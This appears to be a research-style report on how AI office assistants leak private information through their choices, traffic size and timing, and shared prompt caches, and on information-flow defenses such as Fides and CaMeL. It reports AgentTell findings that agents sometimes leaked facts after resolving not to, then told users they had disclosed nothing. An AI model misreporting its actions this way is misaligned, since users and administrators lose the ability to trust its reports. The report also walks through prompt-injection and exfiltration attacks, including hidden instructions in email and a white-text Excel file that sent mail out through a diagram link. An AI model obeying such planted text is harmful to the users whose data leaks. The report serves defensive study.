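An extra minute is tolerable for a research report. Fetching more than four times as many pages may be harder to accept, since some websites limit automated traffic. SOR also can't hide the words of a search query from the search engine.

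### Choices that reveal an earlier task

SNOOP mostly recovers what the agent is working on at that moment. Secrets in a mailbox are usually background material, which the assistant may have read for a different purpose. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such material also influences the assistant's later choices.

In each test, a browsing agent first looked something up on one site, such as the user's job title in a staff directory. It then did a different task on a second site, which offered several specific options and one general option. The user had told the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details. The second site contained no injected instructions, and the general option also completed the task.

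The agents nevertheless picked the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of sessions. They picked the same option in only 1.2% of sessions in which a different fact applied. If a website considers four facts equally likely, one matching pick raises the probability of the corresponding fact from 25% to:

0.611 / (0.611 + 3 × 0.012) ≈ 94%

Some agents leaked what they had learned after writing in their notes that they would not share it. They wrote such notes in 18.1% of sessions, and 56.7% of those sessions still ended with the matching pick. In about a third of all leaking sessions, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information, so administrators can't rely on an agent's own report of what it revealed.

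Shahriar and colleagues measured leakage as the increase in matching picks compared with sessions in which the agent had not seen the private fact. The table shows the four scenarios closest to office work.

| Private fact | General option on the second site | Increase in matching picks, range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The user's occupation | Browse general resources | 80–100 percentage points |
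| The user's access level in a workspace | Connect with read-only access | 67–93 percentage points |
| Which document the user owns | None of these are the user's, upload a new file | 68–100 percentage points |
| Which confidential item the user is working on | None of these are mine, start a new one | 71–100 percentage points |

The last two scenarios probably overstate the problem. One of the listed documents belonged to the user, so the agent could protect the user's privacy only by making a false statement. The task instructions also conflicted with the privacy request, for instance by asking the agent to file a note under "whichever item applies" to the user. The occupation test is fairer in one respect, because an agent can browse general resources without lying. Leakage there was just as high. But that test also asked for the "most relevant" resources, so the agents may have been following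 the more specific of two conflicting instructions.

The average increase was 70.7 percentage points when the first task required the private fact, and 32.0 points when the fact was merely on the page. The agent had usually copied the fact into its notes before moving on if the task required it, but usually had not otherwise. An enterprise assistant that retrieves a dozen emails to answer one question is therefore most likely to reveal information it took from the one or two it used.

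AgentTell shows that one ordinary click can leak a fact from an unrelated task, even without an added link, and SNOOP shows how much an attacker can learn by arranging a series of clicks. Neither study used a real mailbox, and Shahriar and colleagues built simple artificial websites whose options were unusually easy to tell apart.

### From web pages to mail and calendars

SNOOP can work against an office assistant only if the assistant chooses outside pages while it has mail or calendar entries in its input. Copilot's ordinary web search only queries Bing, so it makes no page choices that an outside website could observe. Researcher, Microsoft's report-writing agent in Copilot, comes closer to meeting this condition because it can browse websites and combine them with a user's work data. Microsoft gives administrators a setting for Researcher's access to that data.

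According to Microsoft, Researcher browses in a temporary virtual computer, uses only sources that the user approves and asks before it signs in anywhere. Asking before sign-in would not stop SNOOP, because a page of public links requires no sign-in. Source approval might stop it if the user has to approve each new website and is suspicious of an unfamiliar one. Nobody has published a test of SNOOP on Researcher.

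The private material must also influence which pages the assistant opens. There is some evidence that company files influence what research agents send out. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which combined synthetic company documents with web pages. A second model saw only the agent's search queries and tried to infer facts contained in the documents. It succeeded at least partly in 34.0% of tasks with a small Qwen3 model. This signal differs from SNOOP's because the queries contained the agent's own words, sometimes including the company's name or a figure from a file.

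Gurung and colleagues also found that training the model only to complete its tasks raised leakage to 51.8%. Adding a penalty for revealing queries reduced leakage to 6.5%, and the model still completed more tasks than before training. A similar penalty for revealing clicks might work against SNOOP without the extra downloads, but they did not test this.

Email would make parts of the attack easier. An outsider could put four links in an email to the finance director instead of altering a page. Giving each recipient different links would also show whose assistant had opened one, which is hard to tell when requests come from a cloud provider's servers. But the assistant would have to open links in email without being asked, which a cautious product could prevent. Some mail security filters also open every link in an incoming message to check for malware, which could hide which link the assistant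 chose, much as SOR does.

The director might notice before an outsider could finish six rounds by email. But the outsider may need only one well-chosen set of links to learn a single yes/no fact, such as whether a merger is planned. The outsider would also need to know how often assistants choose the same link when no merger is planned, since a link about acquisitions might interest any finance department.

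An outsider can also learn from how the assistant handles a calendar, as in the earlier example of the director's meeting slots. SOR can't protect this kind of choice because the assistant can't accept four meeting times and use only one, as it can when downloading web pages. A company could have the assistant always accept the earliest free time, without considering what the other entries are about. The reply would still reveal that earlier times were busy, but the subject of a private meeting could no longer affect the reply.

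## Inferring topics and prompts from encrypted traffic and response times

Someone who runs the office Wi-Fi or works for the company's internet provider can record the encrypted traffic between an employee and an assistant. They can't read the words, but the size and timing of the messages may show what the conversation is about. Unlike SNOOP, this attack doesn't require the assistant to visit a website.

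Response times can leak information even to someone with no access to the network. Some providers save the computation from one prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. If a provider reuses it across customers, one customer can infer from a fast reply that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening text.

### What encryption leaves visible

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Many services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. The connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, which hides the content of each message but not its length:

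encrypted size = original size + constant

If the constant overhead is 200 bytes, an observer who sees messages of 206, 203 and 208 bytes knows that the service sent pieces of 6, 3 and 8 bytes. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) point out in *Whisper Leak* that this is not a flaw in TLS, which was never meant to hide lengths.

A sequence of lengths narrows down the possible sentences. In 2024 Weiss and two colleagues trained a language model to find plausible text that fits such a sequence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

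Timing adds information when a service uses speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. Predictable text then arrives sooner. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstract of a study that tested four versions of this technique. Using only the traffic, the researchers identified which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, with more than 75% accuracy. When they made the model's wording more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the version, compared with 2% for guessing.

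### How Whisper Leak recognizes a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one chosen topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models then on the market. For background traffic, they added 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora.

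For every answer, the researchers recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They trained three types of classifier on these sequences, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for the final test. Each classifier estimates the probability that a conversation is on the topic, and the observer sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

The classifiers' scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models and between 71% and 94% on the other 11. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, compared with 64% for timing alone. Traffic from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, was harder to classify, with a score of 83.5%.

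### Finding one conversation in 10,000

The researchers also estimated how the attack would perform with 10,000 background conversations for every conversation on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could catch 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision (no false alarms). For eight of those models, the projected precision was still 100% when the observer caught half.

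The test behind these projections was much smaller. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tried to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among 2,343 background conversations, a fifth of those collected, would explain the drop:

precision = 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) ≈ 10.5%

So "100% precision" probably means that the classifier wrongly flagged none of about 2,300 conversations. The true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.13% (at 95% confidence), or 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. For an observer who catches a fifth of the target conversations, precision would then be:

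0.2 / (0.2 + 13) ≈ 1.5%

Microsoft's public account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says that these figures are projections. But it also says that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive topics, which is more than the data can support.

The attack is more convincing against someone already under suspicion. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a finance director is asking about an acquisition at 10%, and has a classifier for that topic with the same error rates. Even at the pessimistic false positive rate, an alarm gives:

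P(acquisition | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.0013) ≈ 94%

If there is no alarm, the estimate falls only to about 8%, because the classifier misses most conversations on the topic.

A real office would probably produce more false alarms than this. The background set included questions about rainbows and coding courses, which are easy to tell from questions about money laundering, but a finance department asks many questions that resemble one about an acquisition. The department's assistant would also base its answers on retrieved emails and files, which an outsider can't reproduce when training the classifier. McDonald and Bar Or did not test an assistant connected to a mailbox.

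### Padding and other fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, and Mistral did so in September. Microsoft fixed it in October for the models on its Azure cloud service. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

OpenAI added an "obfuscation" field to each streamed message and filled it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this method, and Mistral's new "p" field works similarly. The researchers measured the effect of padding on Azure and simulated two alternatives. The results below are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

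| Defense | How it works | Classifier's score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Packet injection | Adds fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft says that the attack on Azure is no longer a practical risk. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with that claim, because scores in this range can accompany very poor precision when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on Azure's GPT-4o mini, but an observer who wanted to catch 10% of the target conversations had a projected precision of 2.3%. Microsoft's view is therefore reasonable when an observer is searching through thousands of conversations. It is less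 reassuring for an employee whom the observer already suspects, since false alarms matter much less in that case.

Microsoft also suggests using a VPN on untrusted networks and choosing services that don't stream. An answer sent all at once reveals its total length and delay, but not the length of each word.

### What traffic reveals about tool use

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they pause to use tools. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a system that learns these patterns. A web search, for example, produces one burst of traffic during retrieval and another during the summary. An image request produces some text, a wait and then a large transfer.

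AgentPrint distinguished five types of activity with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 of 0.866. Zhang and colleagues then guessed which of 12 occupational groups a user belonged to from the agents they used over time. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where AI is most useful, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure was 58.9% across all occupations and 69.1% for 49 real people, based on their usage preferences.

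These results suggest that an observer could learn that an employee regularly uses a legal or medical agent, which may be sensitive in itself. Learning what the agent is doing at a given moment is harder. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 methods of traffic analysis on them. When sorting the agent's work into five broad kinds, the best method was right 72.7% of the time. The eight methods they tested on individual steps, sorted into 47 groups, were right only 36% to 46% of the time. These methods often confused steps with similar traffic, such as searching the web and fetching a page.

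Li and colleagues also found that traffic reveals little about intent when two tasks involve the same steps. Four of the methods detected nearly all attacks on websites but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code, because these looked like ordinary programming. Likewise, the traffic from drafting a merger agreement probably looks much like the traffic from drafting an office lease.

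The agents in that study ran on the user's side of the connection, where an observer could see them contact other services. Copilot searches a mailbox from within Microsoft's cloud, so an observer on the office network would see only the request, a delay and the answer. It would be hard to tell from these whether Copilot had read the director's mail, calendar or files.

Padding doesn't hide the sequence of steps. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and research. A classifier identified the task about 86% of the time. With all information about message sizes removed, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier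 was trained on teams organized differently, so an observer would need to train it on a good copy of the company's setup.

Companies can use these signals too. *Detecting Shadow AI* and *ANT* both present traffic analysis as a way to find or audit employees' agents without reading private content. An employer who can recognize agents this way may also learn which employees use a medical agent.

### Response times and shared caches

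A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. Prompt caching saves the results of that work so that the provider can skip it when another prompt begins with exactly the same text, which makes the answer start sooner. If the earlier prompt came from someone else, the shorter delay can reveal how that person's prompt began.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token came back. The researchers compared 250 of these measurements with 250 for entirely new prompts. Without caching, the two sets should look alike, so the researchers reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they measured would occur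 by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure did so only for embedding models, which turn text into the vectors that a retrieval index stores. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within one organization, as documented. DeepSeek had a cache, but its response times did not reveal it.

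Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. OpenAI now says that each organization's prompt cache is separate. Members of the same organization still share a cache for prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, according to Jaiswal's *Prompt Caching 101* (2024). Gu and colleagues saw a slight risk in sharing within an organization, because a chief executive may send the model information that other employees should not have.

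Suppose a human resources department builds an assistant on such a service, and an employee there pastes in a long complaint. A manager with a copy of the complaint could send the same text a few minutes later and check whether the answer starts unusually fast. A fast start would show that somebody had just been working on the complaint, whereas testing the retrieval index would show only that the department has it.

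The manager would also have to reproduce everything that came before the complaint. If the employee typed "Summarize this for the lawyers" first, a prompt without those words would not match. OpenAI usually clears a cache after five to ten minutes without use, so the manager would have to send the matching prompt before then.

Recovering unknown text is much harder. To guess a prompt word by word, an attacker would need to detect one additional cached token, which Gu and colleagues could not do reliably. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the guessed text into the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three attacks that reconstructed prompts with 100% success. Gu and colleagues doubted that the earlier simulations posed a real threat, noting that one ran without network delays and needed over 200 measurements per token.

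They thought a known template with a few private details might be an easier target. If the attacker tried each colleague's name in the redundancy letter from the earlier example, a wrong name near the top would end the match there, while the right name would let the service reuse the whole letter. The difference in response time could be easy to measure if the letter was long. The attacker would still need to know how the original prompt began.

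### Separating caches or hiding their use

Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak between users. *Mirage* (2026) describes this as the most direct defense but notes that it loses the savings from text that many users share. Gu and colleagues expected that loss to be small, since different people rarely send the same long opening. An enterprise assistant is an exception, because every employee's prompt may start with the same standing instructions. The provider could share the cached instructions and keep everything after them separate, since an employee would learn nothing about a colleague from a match on the instructions alone.

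Researchers have also tried keeping one shared cache and delaying the fast answers so that they look slow. Sun and Xiao (2026) show in *Where the Savings Go* that this fails because a server that skips work on one request starts the next one sooner, so every request waiting behind it finishes earlier. An attacker can surround a test prompt with small requests of their own and time those instead.

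In Sun and Xiao's tests, this attack beat defenses that disguise only the test prompt's own answer. The share of cached texts it correctly identified was 96 to 99 percentage points higher than the share of other texts it wrongly flagged. Reducing that gap to 10 points required random delays 9 to 16 times longer than the time saved by caching. They also proved that customers can't benefit from one another's cached text without some leakage, so only the provider gains if there is none.

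A recommended defense is to keep a separate cache for each group of people who trust one another. The model provider often can't arrange this alone, because it sees only which account a question comes from. If a company's assistant sends every employee's questions through one account, the company has to tell the provider which employees' questions to keep separate.

### How the two leaks fit Microsoft's class

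Both leaks let an attacker draw conclusions about inference-time input with some degree of confidence, but neither reveals the text itself. A cache test fits Microsoft's definition fairly well because the attacker has to send prompts to the model through its normal interface, although the information comes from the server's cache and not from the model.

Whisper Leak fits less well because the observer never uses the model. But it would be odd to exclude it for that reason, since the observer still learns the same kind of information about a user's prompt.

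McDonald and Bar Or report that Microsoft rated Whisper Leak as moderate in severity. They do not say which category Microsoft used. Input extraction seems the closest row in the AI table, but it allows only important or low ratings. The rows that allow a moderate rating all concern training data, which Whisper Leak does not reveal. Microsoft may have used its discretion or a different scale.

Cache tests, like tests of a retrieval index, are hard to place in the table. A test that shows somebody recently sent a known complaint resembles membership inference, but one that reveals the name in a redundancy letter recovers part of another user's input and could be rated important as input extraction.

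## Information-flow control and the leaks it leaves open

Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity and trust, and blocks actions that would move it where its label forbids. It doesn't need to recognize an attack, so it can stop one like EchoLeak even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions, if the policy treats image requests as outgoing data. It is much weaker when no private data leaves but the assistant's decision to act reveals the secret.

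Fides and CaMeL, both from 2025, are examples of information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built Fides at Microsoft and presented it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL. Both systems draw on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023 and explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In this pattern, one language model, the planner, chooses the actions without reading outside material, and a second, quarantined model reads that material but can't use any tools.

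### One email, step by step

Suppose the finance director tells the assistant, "Summarize this supplier's email and reply." The email asks when the company will renew its contract. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to include the latest message about Halden. Fides could handle the task like this:

1. Fides fetches the email and labels it "untrusted", because an outsider wrote it. A second label lists who may read it, in this case the director and the supplier. The director's own request counts as trusted.
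2. Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner has the quarantined model write a summary and a draft reply. Both inherit the email's labels.
4. The planner asks to send the draft, and Fides checks the labels against the company's policy.

A policy for sending email might require that the decision to send and the recipient's address come from trusted material, and that every recipient is allowed to read the text. The reply passes because the director asked for it, the supplier is allowed to read it, and the address can count as trusted if the mail server has authenticated the sender. The hidden instruction might have spoiled the draft, but it could not have brought in the Halden message, because the planner never saw the instruction and the quarantined model could not fetch the message.

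Now suppose the director also wants the assistant to check the renewal date in a message from the chief executive, which happens to discuss Halden. Only people who may read both emails may read a reply based on them:

{director, supplier} ∩ {director, chief executive} = {director}

Fides would block this reply or ask the director to approve it. It would do so even if the draft contained only a harmless date, because the labels record where the text came from, not what it says. The same rule also prevents accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answering a backlog of emails might send unreleased sales figures to a curious colleague.

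CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a short program before the assistant reads the email. For this task, it would look roughly like this:

```
email   = get_email(supplier)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this email", email)
reply   = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", email)
address = quarantined_model("Find the reply address", email)
show_to_user(summary)
send_email(to=address, body=reply)
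```

An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the tags. If the supplier's email contained an attacker's address, the quarantined model might extract it, and the plan would still look correct. But the tag would show that the address came from an untrusted email, so the policy could require approval. Willison's original pattern had no protection against this.

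CaMeL's fixed plan is a problem when the next step depends on what the email says. Fides is more flexible because its planner can read a variable's contents, but Fides then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted. The planner can also ask the quarantined model a yes/no question about the email, so the planner receives at most one bit of untrusted information.

### Guarantees and completed tasks

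Both systems guarantee that a tool call can't send labeled data where the policy forbids, however an attacker words an email. The guarantees depend on the labels and policies being right, and on the user, the planner and the tools being trustworthy. Separating the two models is not enough without the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when CaMeL's policy checks were off, and that CaMeL blocked every attack when they were on.

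Researchers usually measure how much information-flow control reduces an agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. They count how many tasks the agent completes, then hide malicious instructions in the data it reads and count how many attacks succeed. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o, and 21 on Fides without policy checks. With the checks on, AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected them and found that none had broken a policy.

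The price was a large drop in completed tasks.

| Setting | No protection | Labels and policy checks only | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Some of these failures are intentional, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which looks exactly like a successful attack. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's average lead over labels and checks alone grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

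Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a rate of 67%. In a later test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL's released code blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. Setup may explain part of the difference between the CaMeL results. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns, because its planner writes code to handle the results before seeing them. AgentDojo doesn't supply these descriptions by default.

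Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control because the unprotected agent in the benchmark never asks permission, whereas real products usually make a person approve consequential actions. They counted those approvals in tests with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the benchmark, while Fides needed about 19 to complete a similar share of tasks. With no approvals allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks and Fides completed 50%. Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planner knows the labels and policies, completed 59%.

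Kolluri and colleagues have a good point, because people who constantly get approval requests tend to stop reading them. But a company that currently lets its assistant act without approval would still notice the lost tasks.

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft released Fides as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. It has also added experimental Fides support to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Both releases are for developers, and neither adds Fides to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft warns that developers must label each data source themselves, and that the framework treats unlabeled data as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a calendar connection, an agent could send the calendar's contents anywhere.

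Two later papers extend CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) adds a step that checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents keep up to 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents. The agents' plans contain many branches for different situations. An attacker couldn't add a step to a plan, but a fake cookie notice could trick the agent into taking the wrong branch. Branches can also leak private data when that data determines which one the agent takes.

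### When the decision carries the secret

Suppose the director tells the assistant to fetch a law firm's public page on merger approvals only if the week's calendar contains a meeting with Halden:

```
if calendar_contains("Halden"):
    fetch(merger_page)
```

As in the coffee-cup example, the request contains nothing private, but whether it arrives depends on private data. If the page's owner knows about the instruction and can recognize the assistant's requests, they can tell each week whether there is a meeting, which is one bit of information.

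Fides can catch some versions of this. If the planner reads the calendar and then writes out the page's address, the address inherits the calendar's label, and Fides can block the request. But if it uses an address it saved earlier from a public source, the address keeps its public label. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees an agent's tool calls may learn a limited amount from the agent's decisions.

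The gap exists because Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which requires any given sequence of steps to have the same visible effects whatever the private data contains. Fetching the page meets this requirement because the request looks the same whatever is in the calendar. Explicit secrecy applies to each sequence separately, so it doesn't cover the difference between a week in which the assistant fetches the page and a week in which it doesn't.

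Noninterference, a stronger property, requires everything an outsider can see to be the same for any two calendars. Costa and colleagues considered this too restrictive, because an agent that had read private data could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. The weaker guarantee that Fides provides helps explain why it had so little effect on SNOOP when Liang and colleagues tested it.

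Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, describe three similar leaks in CaMeL:

- Loop counts: if a plan fetches a page once for every meeting with Halden, the page's owner can count the meetings.
- Errors: if a step fails only when a certain file exists, the error reveals the file. An outsider might notice because the plan's later steps never happen.
- Timing: if a step takes longer for some private values than for others, the delay before the next visible action reveals something about the value.

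They recommend capping or combining repeated requests, treating errors as ordinary results so that the plan continues, and making each sensitive step last as long as its slowest case. They report no tests of these fixes. The last fix could make an assistant very slow, because a single call to a language model can take seconds and the slowest call may take far longer than a typical one.

### The price of closing the gap

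A direct solution is to label decisions as well as data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does this by giving every step inside an "if" the label of its condition. In the calendar example, the fetch gets the calendar's private label. A website may receive only public data, so SPA rejects the plan.

SPA checks both branches before running anything, so it rejects the plan whether or not there is a meeting. If it stopped the plan only in weeks with a meeting, the missing later steps could reveal the meeting. But SPA does stop a running plan when a tool fails, so a failure inside a private branch could still cause the error leak by preventing a later public request.

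Turning on SPA's checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%. Most of that loss came from rules about trust, since many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on text from outside. Girrens and Wang did not measure the loss from labeling decisions alone, which is probably smaller.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a more lenient approach, in which a separate model compares a proposed output with the protected records and releases it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. The paper reports very low leakage, but a request for a public web page may look unrelated to the calendar even when a meeting triggered it. If outputs are blocked only when a matching record exists, a refusal could also reveal that the record exists, as happened with the merger in the earlier example.

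Another option is to make visible actions independent of private data, as selection-obfuscated retrieval (SOR) does for web pages. Here, the assistant would fetch the merger page every week, even though some of the downloads would be unnecessary. Like SOR, this approach can't protect actions that commit the company to something, such as telling the supplier whether the contract will be renewed.

The assistant could also act somewhat randomly. Differential privacy adds random noise so that any one record can change the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy but less accurate results.

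Suppose the assistant deliberately makes the wrong choice in a fixed share of weeks, skipping the page when there is a meeting or fetching it when there isn't. With a 25% error rate, a request is three times as likely in a week with a meeting (75% against 25%), so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the page's owner starts with a 10% estimate, then after a request:

P(meeting | request) = (0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 25%

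| Wrong choices | ε | Bits revealed per week, if a meeting is as likely as not | Owner's estimate after a request, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 1 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 25% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 25% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.03 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 10% |

At the 25% rate, the director does not get the page in a quarter of the weeks when it is needed. Noise does less harm to statistics about thousands of people, because one record hardly changes the total. But people often ask an office assistant about a single contract or meeting, which is what differential privacy is designed to hide.

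Repetition also weakens the protection. If an outsider could make the assistant choose again about the same meeting, with fresh noise each time, every request would triple the odds, and five requests would raise the estimate from 10% to 96%. The assistant could prevent this by reusing its first random choice, but it would have to recognize when two differently worded questions concerned the same fact.

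A company can instead limit how many questions each person may ask, although colleagues can get around this by sharing answers. A limit that applies only to restricted files also leaks information, because a person who reaches the limit learns that such a file exists. Applying the limit to every question avoids this leak but interferes with ordinary work.

### Why some inference remains

If the right action depends on a private fact, an assistant that always takes the right action reveals something about that fact to whoever sees the action. The assistant can prevent this leak by making its actions independent of the fact, but then it can't act on what it knows. Adding randomness to its actions can reduce the leak, but only by making it sometimes take the wrong action.

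The conflict applies only to actions that other people can see. The assistant can use the whole calendar in an answer that only the director reads. A company could therefore let the assistant draft replies but not send them. That would give the director more work, and a reply the director sends without much thought could still reveal the same fact.

Reducing how much each action reveals may be enough in practice. Fides can help by adding the type of output to its labels. A company's policy can then allow a yes/no answer or a choice from a short list where it would block free text. Costa and colleagues argue that these short outputs are less useful to someone trying to steal information.

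That argument is strong for long secrets such as the nine-digit code, because extracting one takes enough queries that the company has time to notice. But a single answer can reveal a planned merger or layoff, so companies need stricter rules for sensitive yes/no facts than a general limit on bits provides.

Prudentia's users approve individual actions. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting them mark private data as generally safe to release, because whether it is safe depends too much on the situation. Approving actions works only if users understand what each action would reveal. Microsoft suggests that approval requests show which data the agent would share and with whom, but in the calendar example the director would see only a public web address.

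## What Microsoft pays for inferential findings

Microsoft's bounty programs pay outside researchers who privately report vulnerabilities. The program for consumer Copilot treats inferential information disclosure as a separate category, with awards of up to $8,000 for a critical flaw, $4,000 for an important one and $1,000 for a moderate one. But under Microsoft's severity table, only model stealing can be critical, so inferring a company's confidential content earns at most $4,000.

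Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product, had a dedicated program for just 30 days in early 2026.

### The consumer and enterprise programs

The standing consumer program covers Copilot on the web, in Windows, in the Edge browser, in mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*. Researchers must test with a personal account, so the program excludes flaws that appear only when Copilot reads an employer's mailbox.

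The enterprise program ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and covered Microsoft 365 Copilot in Outlook, Teams, Word, SharePoint and other office products. Microsoft limited it to participants in the invitation-only live part of Zero Day Quest, its annual hacking event.

The table shows each program's maximum payment for a high-quality report. The consumer amounts are from May 2026. The enterprise program paid nothing for moderate flaws.

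| Category | Consumer, critical | Consumer, important | Consumer, moderate | Enterprise, critical | Enterprise, important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| SQL and command injection | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Information disclosure (direct) | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
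| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Code injection flaws let an attacker run their own code on a service. Microsoft paid five times as much for an important code injection flaw as for an important inferential disclosure flaw. It paid 50% more for direct disclosure than for inferential disclosure in its consumer program, but the same for both in its enterprise program.

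Microsoft pays only the highest award when a report qualifies for several, so researchers have a reason to argue about its category. In the earlier example, a hidden instruction makes the finance director's assistant accept a meeting only if the mailbox mentions Halden. Microsoft would pay up to $8,000 if it classified this as a critical prompt injection, but only up to $4,000 if it classified it as input extraction.

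A finding could earn more under the command injection row, which goes up to $20,000. Microsoft lists command injection as the weakness behind SearchLeak. The separate row for inference manipulation suggests that Microsoft does not normally pay the higher amount for a prompt injection, but this is not in the program rules.

Microsoft can also pay more than the listed amounts at its discretion, based on a flaw's severity and impact and the quality of the report.

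### Enterprise Copilot outside the event

In 2025 the researcher Adam Logue found a way to steal email through Microsoft 365 Copilot and reportedly received no bounty. Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes the attack, which began when a user asked Copilot to summarize an Excel file. The file contained hidden instructions, in white text, to search for the user's recent emails instead. Copilot then encoded what it found and put it into a link inside a diagram.

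The diagram used Mermaid, a tool that turns short text descriptions into charts. Logue's instructions made the diagram look like a login button with a padlock. When a user clicked it to see the supposedly protected document, the click sent the encoded emails to the attacker's server. This was direct disclosure, because the attacker could decode the emails word for word.

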